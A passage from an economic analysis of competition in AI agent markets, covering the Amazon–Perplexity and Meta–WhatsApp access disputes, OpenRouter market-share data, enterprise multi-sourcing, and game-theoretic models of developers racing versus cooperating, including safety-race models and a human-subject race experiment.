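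Both arguments could be right, because one is about shops and other online services and the other is about the agents that use them. Agents might make it easier to leave a shop but harder to leave the assistant that knows its owner's tastes and has the best discounts. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in may move from platforms to agents. In response, they suggest open-source agents and records of which services an agent considered and why it chose one. These would help expose favouritism but wouldn't stop a large assistant from negotiating better prices.

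Who gains probably depends largely on whether people use several assistants. If shoppers can easily send the same request to two assistants, a shop that refuses one still reaches those shoppers through the other. If each shopper relies on one assistant, that assistant controls the shop's access to that shopper.

### Amazon and outside shopping agents

The best-known test of connection without consent is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop its agents from covertly entering Amazon's shop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked.

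On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the agent out while the case continued. The court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the customer had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect because an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

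The Ninth Circuit then threw out the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any other browser would. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The judges concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool. Amazon sued under federal and Californian hacking laws, which both require a person to have gained access without permission, so both claims failed at this stage.

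Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court rejected another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling was an important but narrow win for outside agents. It may not cover an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there. It also doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in, and Amazon can still block agents technically or argue that they break its terms of service.

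Amazon soon did both. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that Perplexity's own servers contradict. The August ruling depended on the technical details, so a finding that Perplexity misdescribed them could matter a great deal. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

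Amazon said it blocked Muse because the agent doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. The concerns about identity and passwords are reasonable, and technical standards could address them. The concern about personalised pages is partly commercial, because those pages let Amazon decide what shoppers see. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

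Amazon also argues that a business should be free to decide whether to take part in another company's shopping service. Even an agent that identified itself and handled passwords perfectly would then need permission, which suggests that better security alone wouldn't end the dispute. Amazon's behaviour fits Van Hove's argument about large networks fairly well, although Amazon is protecting its control over shoppers as well as its lead in buyers and sellers.

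### WhatsApp and the law on access

In Europe, Meta has been on the other side of a similar dispute. Its new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp shut out rival AI assistants, leaving users with only Meta's own. Meta later offered rivals access for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered it to restore access while an antitrust investigation continues (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. Meta said it would appeal.

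The fee dispute resembles the earlier example. Meta complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. It ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages.

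Meta is right that carrying other companies' messages costs money, but a fee can also exceed that cost and protect Meta's assistant from competition. In the example with 800 and 200 members, the large operator wanted a fee of at least 480 even though connecting cost nothing. A regulator could let Meta recover its costs but not charge extra to make up for its lost advantage. It would need reliable cost figures to do so, which may be one reason the Commission chose the simpler solution of restoring the old terms.

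WhatsApp might become more attractive if it offered several good assistants. Meta's willingness to exclude rival assistants suggests that it cares more about its own assistant's position than about this benefit. So the size of a network doesn't fully explain its owner's decisions when the owner also sells something that uses the network.

Several older laws require companies to share data or connect their services, though legislators wrote most of them before AI agents became common. Marro and Torr list the main ones:

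| Rule | What it requires | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU antitrust decision against Microsoft, 2004 | Microsoft must disclose the specifications of some of its protocols | Serves as a precedent for ordering a dominant firm to open its interfaces |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Companies must give people their personal data in a machine-readable form | Lets an agent move its owner's data to another service |
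| EU Digital Markets Act | The largest messaging services must connect with smaller ones on core functions | Links messaging networks, but not assistants or shops in general |
| UK Open Banking Standard | Banks give other companies access to accounts when customers agree | Shows how a customer could authorise an outside agent |
| US 21st Century Cures Act | Health-care companies may not block the exchange of health information | Helps agents that work with medical records |

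In the United States, the ACCESS Act of 2021 would have required large platforms to open up to competitors, but it lapsed without becoming law.

A member who moves from the network of 800 to the network of 200 can take their order history along, but will have 600 fewer potential partners unless the two networks connect. A right to one's data therefore helps most when the main obstacle to switching is having to start again, for example with an assistant that has learned its owner's habits. It helps less when moving would mean losing customers or suppliers.

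Marro and Torr doubt that regulators can act quickly enough, because a dominant platform may have strengthened its position by the time a new rule takes effect. The WhatsApp order weakens this objection a little. Regulators began examining Meta's new terms in 2025 and intervened in June 2026, long before finishing their investigation. But the order covers one messaging service and is based on competition law, so the Commission would have to build another case to help an agent that wants to enter an online shop.

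Open Banking is probably the closest model for a general rule. The customer decides which outside company can use the account, and the company has to identify itself and follow security standards. A similar rule for shopping would meet Amazon's objections about hidden agents and stored passwords, but Amazon could no longer refuse an agent that its customer had chosen. Legislators would also have to limit what Amazon could charge for access, since a high enough fee would have much the same effect as refusing.

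## What AI markets show so far

The disputes over Amazon and WhatsApp show that large companies want to protect their positions, but not whether any of them is winning. If a network effect is tipping a market, the leader's share should keep rising, changes of leader should become rare, and customers should stay mainly because others are there. AI markets in 2025 and 2026 mostly don't show this pattern. A few companies are far ahead of the rest, but in the markets with good records, the leader has changed repeatedly. A network effect is most likely in marketplaces where agents with different owners trade, and these have hardly started.

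### Models

The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every developer. Customers there can switch models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks 358 versions of models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. In early 2025 one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned more than 80 per cent of what customers paid. The market had not tipped to that version, however. Anthropic released a successor that February, and within four weeks the older version had lost three-quarters of its share.

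Other leading versions also lost revenue share quickly. The typical one lost half of its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 per cent of its original share after a year. Its revenue in dollars hardly changed, because the market grew about twelvefold in that time.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the share that older versions lost, so most of it did not stay with the same developer. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took customers mainly from older Sonnets. The two results are compatible because the first is an average over many product families and the second covers only one. Anthropic, Google and xAI were each the leading developer on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

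Zhang and colleagues explain the turnover by how strongly customers respond to quality. They estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times its share, other things being equal. If θ is this sensitivity (2.74), s is a version's share and g is the rate at which its rivals improve, the version's share shrinks at a rate of about

θ(1 − s)g

When rivals improve by a tenth of a standard deviation, an unchanged version with a small share loses about 24 per cent of that share.

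The formula has no term for the number of people who use a version, so the study didn't test for a network effect. But a strong network effect would have slowed the leaders' fall, because a version with 80 per cent of revenue would have been attractive for its size alone. A network effect would also be surprising here, since customers of a language model don't normally deal with one another through it.

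How quickly a leading model version loses share depends on the task. Its share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation. Customers presumably stop looking once a model translates well enough, so a lasting leader in translation wouldn't be a sign that the market is tipping towards a single winner.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the market's concentration index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. That is like going from about two equal-sized companies to almost five.

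### Downloadable models from China

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated how the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fared on OpenRouter as such competitors multiplied:

| Week beginning | Tokens processed, all models (trillions) | Tokens processed, the four labs' closed models (trillions) | Four labs' share |
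|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs lost almost two-thirds of their share in six months, even though customers nearly tripled their use of these models.

Chinese models have since moved further ahead. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Two DeepSeek models processed 38 per cent of all tokens. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

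DeepSeek leads in tokens, but the ranking by spending is different. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of OpenRouter spending on writing software, the largest category, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, since the platform attracts developers who want that option. Its figures exclude purchases made directly from AI companies or through the large cloud providers. The data are therefore good evidence that a lead in models can disappear when customers can switch easily, but they don't show how many AI customers overall are able to do so.

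Even on OpenRouter, a cheaper model doesn't automatically win. In a study cited by Taboga, closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens between May and September 2025, at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90 per cent as well. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. That comparison understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more. Some customers do switch for large savings. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

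Taboga argues that customers pay for a whole service, including tools, reliable capacity and a company they can hold responsible, and that downloadable model weights replace only part of it. Share prices fit this argument fairly well. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell by 35 and 17 per cent over the next trading days. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses around them, fell by about 1 per cent. Other news moved markets on the same days, so the comparison is only suggestive.

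### Agent tools for businesses

Businesses outside OpenRouter seem more likely to add suppliers than replace them. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 per cent of business teams changed model provider within a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes a survey of 100 executives at very large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The share of companies with three or more families of models "in testing or production" rose from 68 to 81 per cent. Several articles report this as the share running three or more families, as does a chart in Messer (2026), *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, but the survey also counted companies that were only trying out a third family. The 2026 sample was not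 random, and even if both samples had been, the 13-point rise would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, assuming the earlier survey was the same size.

Usage records suggest the same. The monitoring company Datadog found that 69 per cent of companies in its data ran three or more models, as Knowles (2026) reports in *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*. That figure would include a company running three OpenAI models, so the share with three or more suppliers may be lower.

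Firms that multi-home can also rely almost entirely on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. But at most of those firms, one model accounted for more than 90 per cent of use, which looks more like experimentation than a lasting division of work. Still, a firm that has already tested a second supplier can probably switch faster if its main supplier raises prices or falls behind.

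Software that picks a model for each request could make multi-homing more substantial. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that such routing is booming and that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

Estimates of who leads disagree, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
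|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies using the provider's models in production | 78% | 44% |
| *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, for 2025 | Share of business spending on models | 27% | 40% |
| Begeek, for May 2026 | Market share among US companies that pay through Ramp | 39% | 41% |

Ramp provides company cards and expense software. The last row comes from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which reports that Anthropic took the lead in May. By August OpenAI was catching up, which Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) also reports.

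The surveys conflict even on spending. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56 per cent, more than twice the figure in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. The higher figure comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, and the lower one appears to come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. The samples also differ, because Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only very large companies and left out coding start-ups. But both sources show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the market were tipping to OpenAI.

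Rapid growth makes it easier for a challenger to overtake the market leader. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that business spending on AI reached $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. In a market that quadruples, a supplier that kept all its old sales but won no new ones would fall to a quarter of its former share. A leader can therefore lose its position even if its customers stay. If growth slows, challengers will have to win over existing customers, which is harder. One possible sign of a slowdown is that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 per cent in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

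How hard it is to switch providers depends on what a customer has to take along. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured the cost of moving a long conversation between two providers. A provider keeps a processed copy of the conversation for a while and charges much less to read it again, so a customer who leaves loses the discount. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the new provider charged about 20 times the old one's discounted rate per token. It also split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, which brings the factor to about 28, although the difference in the actual bill was smaller. Without the old provider's stored copy, the new provider would have been 44 per cent cheaper. Moving the text itself was therefore not much of a barrier between these two providers.

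Permissions, connections to other software and tests written for one model are harder to move. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that stored memory can make switching harder even as tokens get cheaper. Messer, who founded a company that sells AI services, compares this to Oracle's databases. Customers could move ordinary database commands elsewhere, but many had also written years of business rules in Oracle's own language and had to rewrite them to leave. Agents could create the same problem, though they could also do much of the rewriting.

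Established suppliers have another advantage. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65 per cent of companies preferred their products when these were available, and Microsoft led in both office assistants and coding tools. Companies cited trust, simpler purchasing and links to their existing systems. None of these reasons requires other companies' agents to be on the same network.

### Personal agents and the gatekeeper debate

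The consumer market looks more concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold over 84 per cent of the market for AI agents, according to *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority. PPC Land, a marketing news site, traces this figure to worldwide data for May 2026 from the research company Sensor Tower. The three companies could be close rivals with 28 per cent each, or one could have 70 per cent and the others 7 per cent each.

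Many people use several assistants. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 per cent of 170 active users had two or more, and 52.9 per cent had three or more. Among Claude's users, 31 per cent had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9 per cent of ChatGPT's. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that the market is not consolidating around one winner. But its sample was unusually keen on technology, and an account used only once a month does little to restrain a dominant assistant.

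People mostly formed these habits with chatbots. An agent that books, buys and sends messages needs far more access to its owner's life than a chatbot does. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) notes that the large AI companies have released such agents for ordinary consumers only since mid-2026. Hardly any data exist yet on how often people switch from one agent to another.

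*New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, an Open Markets Institute report summarised by Colville, predicts that a few companies will dominate. Google's assistant can draw on 29 of the company's own products, including Android, Gmail and Maps, and Microsoft's can draw on 18. A start-up can't offer the same connections or place its agent on millions of devices. The winners could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers and influence which news people see.

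Ben Thompson, who writes about technology strategy, reaches a similar conclusion about how large the opportunity is. *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation* (Thompson, 2026) calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators". In his work, an aggregator is a company whose hold on users forces suppliers to come to it. Thompson has 689 apps on his phone and rarely opens most of them. People use apps to get things done, so an agent that does those things for them could come between users and hundreds of companies at once.

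An experiment by the French authority gives some idea of this influence. In May 2026, the authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which websites they visited. When looking for products, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4 per cent of questions, while Gemini consulted YouTube most often, for 19.4 per cent. The authority warns that the test was too limited for firm conclusions, but a shop's visibility may well depend on which assistant its customers use.

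ICLE, a law and economics research centre, instead emphasises the intense rivalry between established companies and newcomers, which release products frequently and keep competing for the best performance. Market shares so far give this view some support. Of the three leading companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google owns a major phone operating system. Microsoft and Meta can offer an agent by default to enormous numbers of users, yet neither is in the top three, so default placement alone does not determine market share. However, the figures may undercount assistants that people use inside Word or WhatsApp.

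The gatekeeper argument is stronger as a warning about personal agents than as a description of today's market. The turnover on OpenRouter is weak evidence against it, because a programmer who switches models by changing one line of text loses much less than a person who leaves an agent that stores details of their family, finances and habits. The Autorité de la concurrence expects stored histories to make switching harder and recommends that users be able to take their histories with them. The danger exists even without a single winner, because a smaller assistant still controls shops' access to the people who use no other.

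### Marketplaces and directories of agents

Reliable market share figures don't seem to exist for marketplaces of agents. OpenAI and Google each back a protocol for shopping agents, but a scan of more than 3 million websites in May 2026 found only 26 that had adopted Google's, according to PPC Land. Walmart's customers were reportedly a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

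Online shops in France still get less than 5 per cent of their traffic from agents. The French authority expects this to reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030, so the market could grow quickly. But most of the sales would be between an agent and an ordinary website, so they wouldn't show whether agents gain from dealing with one another.

The evidence from the four layers is incomplete, but it consistently suggests that network effects do not yet explain why some companies lead. Leading companies have high market shares in models, business tools and consumer assistants, where customers rarely deal with one another. Where customers would deal with one another, too little trade has taken place for a network effect to explain any company's lead.

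### Telling the explanations apart

At least five things could keep a personal agent in the lead, and all of them would produce the same high market share. They differ in which change would weaken the leader:

| Possible cause of the lead | Change that should shrink it |
|---|---|
| Default placement | New phones ask their owners to choose an agent from a list |
| Control of the operating system | Rival agents get the same access to apps, messages and device functions |
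| Stored personal context | Users can move their full history and settings to a rival |
| Capital needs | Rivals can get computing power on the same terms as the leader |
| Agent-to-agent effects | Users of rival networks can deal with everyone on the leading one |

Some early evidence on capital comes from Moonshot, which had to stop accepting new subscribers soon after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A downturn could make this problem worse for small companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with the railways.

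Researchers could use the European order that reopened WhatsApp to rival assistants to test how much distribution matters. If these assistants gain users faster in Europe than in similar countries without such an order, exclusion from WhatsApp was probably holding them back. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Researchers could estimate how much access to one large shop is worth to an agent by comparing the share of frequent Amazon shoppers who give up Muse with the share of other users who do.

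Neither event would measure agent-to-agent effects. Forcing two marketplaces to interconnect could measure them, as it could for networks of people, once agents trade a good deal with each other on both. If newcomers prefer the larger marketplace as strongly after the link as before, something other than the number of agents must be attracting them.

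## When developers would race and when they would cooperate

Developers have to decide how much to spend on winning these markets before anyone knows why the current leaders are ahead. If connected agents become much more valuable as their number grows, developers have a reason to race to own the largest network. They also have a reason to cooperate, because linking their networks would create a lot of value.

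### A contest between two equal developers

Suppose two developers compete for a market in which the winner's prize is W and the loser's is L. Each spends money on the race, for example on computing power or discounts, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A developer that spends x while its rival spends y can expect

L + (W − L) × x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². It should keep spending until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

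(W − L) × y/(x + y)² = 1

Equal developers spend the same amount, so y = x and the condition becomes (W − L)/(4x) = 1. Each therefore spends a quarter of the gap between the two prizes. Together they spend half of it, and each still has only a 50 per cent chance of winning.

Now let the prize be a network of 1,000 members, with nothing for the loser, and assume that developers collect all of a network's value. They could also keep two separate networks of 500, or connect those networks and share the value equally. This is what each developer can expect, after paying for any race:

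| Growth law | Race for the whole market | Two separate networks | Equal connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, total value n² | 250,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| n log n | 1,727 | 3,107 | 3,454 |
| Flat member value of 1 | 250 | 500 | 500 |

Each law has its own units, so values can be compared only within a row. Connecting the two networks doubles their combined value under the quadratic law, from 500,000 to 1,000,000. It adds about 11 per cent under n log n and nothing if the value per member is constant.

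In every row, racing gives the developers half of what an equal connection would. The growth law matters more when they can't agree to connect. Under the quadratic law, a developer expects 250,000 from either a race or a divided market, so it loses nothing on average by racing. Under n log n, it expects 44 per cent less from a race than from a divided market. Steep returns therefore make a peaceful division less attractive, and leave developers choosing between racing and agreeing to connect.

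Steep returns also increase the advantage of winning when the loser survives. If the winner ends up with 600 members and the loser with 400, the gap between their prizes is 38 per cent of the combined value under the quadratic law, 23 per cent under n log n and 20 per cent when value per member is constant.

Developers may still compete for users after linking their networks. With a 600–400 split under the quadratic law, the networks are worth 360,000 and 160,000 when separate, and 600,000 and 400,000 when connected. The gap is 200,000 either way, so each developer would still spend 50,000 trying to become the larger one. For the equal connection in the table, the developers must therefore agree on shares as well as link their networks.

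Competition after developers connect their agents could also pass much of the value to users. Under the quadratic law, each developer would prefer connecting to racing only if it kept more than half of its 500,000 in value.

Racing wastes more when there are more developers. In a contest between five equals, each spends 160,000 on a prize of 1,000,000 and can expect only 40,000 after costs. If the five connected on equal terms instead, each would get 200,000.

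### Why a likely winner may refuse

Real developers are rarely equal. Suppose a better model or a larger customer base makes each unit the leader spends as effective as four spent by its rival. Both then spend 160,000 on the prize of 1,000,000, and the leader wins 80 per cent of the time. After costs, the leader expects 640,000 and its rival 40,000. The leader would therefore refuse to connect on equal terms, which would be worth 500,000 to it, even though the race costs the two developers 320,000 in total.

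In this contest, a developer with a chance p of winning expects p² times the prize. It prefers racing to an equal share when p is above about 71 per cent, because p² is then more than a half.

A side payment can solve this problem. If the weaker developer pays the leader between 140,000 and 460,000 in return for an equal connection, both do better than in the race. But they have to agree on who is ahead. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 640,000, and no division of 1,000,000 can satisfy both. Optimism alone can therefore cause a race that both would avoid if they knew their real chances.

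Developers who agree to limit their spending also have to keep their promises. Suppose two equal developers agree to spend no more than 50,000 each, which gives each an expected gain of 450,000. If one secretly spends about 174,000, its chance of winning rises to 78 per cent and its expected gain to about 603,000. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating early, or a penalty larger than the roughly 153,000 that cheating adds.

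A regulator could instead change the prizes by requiring the networks to connect. Suppose the loser could then expect to keep 300 of the 1,000 members. Under the quadratic law, the winner would get 700,000 and the loser 300,000. Equal developers would each spend 100,000 instead of 250,000, and expect to gain 400,000 after that spending. A developer with an 80 per cent chance of winning would still oppose the rule, because its expected gain would fall from 640,000 to 556,000.

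Not all of the spending is wasteful, though. If developers compete by building better agents, users lose some of that improvement when combined spending falls from 500,000 to 200,000. The argument for mandated access is stronger when developers spend the money mostly on exclusive contracts or on training runs that duplicate one another.

### When speed comes at the expense of safety

Developers can also try to win by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in capability and choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

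Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It is the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize, as a share of the winner's prize, so it can be high even if teams don't dislike one another. In a winner-take-all market, e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when

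s = Δ/e

If the leader is any more careful than this, the second team will overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and a winner-take-all prize, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The access rule in the earlier example, which leaves the loser with 300,000 and the winner with 700,000, lowers e to 0.57 and the chance of disaster to about 48 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

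| Teams | e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A smaller prize gap lowers the danger in every column, and more teams raise it. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because teams that don't know they are behind have less reason to take risks. But when e is 0.5, publishing all capabilities is safer than leaving each team to know only its own.

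Developers could lower e by promising to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study such promises. If the winner gives a third of its prize to its only rival, the rival receives half as much as the winner keeps, and e falls from 1 to 0.5.

The teams in this model choose once and can't react to one another, and the result about information depends heavily on this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

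The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety. If both slow down, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it gives up some of its own progress but is spared some of its rival's. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever firms are ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

| Risk of disaster | What can last |
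|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5, and racing remains stable up to a risk of 1. Steep network returns would probably raise both α and β, since a larger network would gain more and hurt its rival more. If α rises to 3 and β to 2, pacing still becomes possible at 0.5, but racing remains stable up to 1.5. This widens the range of risks over which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

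Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if progress stays hidden for a short enough time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models when firms stop developing and finds a related problem. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does, and poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition.

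Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues warn against it. They probably disagree because only Fudenberg and Koh's model lets firms respond to what they learn. AI developers can respond, as they release new models every few months, so a pacing agreement would benefit from more information about what they are building.

### How much the prize matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a race between three labs, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by 2.5, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys everyone's stake.

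A lab slows down only if an extra month of delay reduces the danger by enough. For three labs, Gan's condition is that the month must cut the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the advantage of arriving a month earlier (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (a half). A lab acting alone would accept a month's delay only if it cut the risk by about 8.3 per cent, and 7.5 percentage points of that are due to the contest for the prize. Labs bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a cut of just 0.25 per cent, because a delay that applies to everyone doesn't change who wins.

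| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| The prize is a quarter of what is at stake, not half | 8% | 49% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| One of three labs slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at each of the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from another group's scenario and set κ so that racing labs would spend half of their computing on capability. The common rule is close to a halt, partly because the model leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. When Gan started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounted for an average of 44 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65 per cent.

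The effect of changing the prize is more informative than the absolute numbers. Halving the prize's share removes most of the spending on capability, even without an agreement between the labs to slow down. Interconnection could have a similar effect if it lets losing developers keep more of the market, because that moves value from the prize to the part that every surviving lab receives.

Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every advance at once, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, so they would still race to some extent.

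### An experiment with human players

*Racing to the Precipice* and its successors assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Their game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe development is faster and cheaper, but the developer may lose its earnings.

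The analysis covered 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time, with the player in front winning 100 points. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

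The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

The rival's behaviour was a stronger predictor of players' choices. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two full models.

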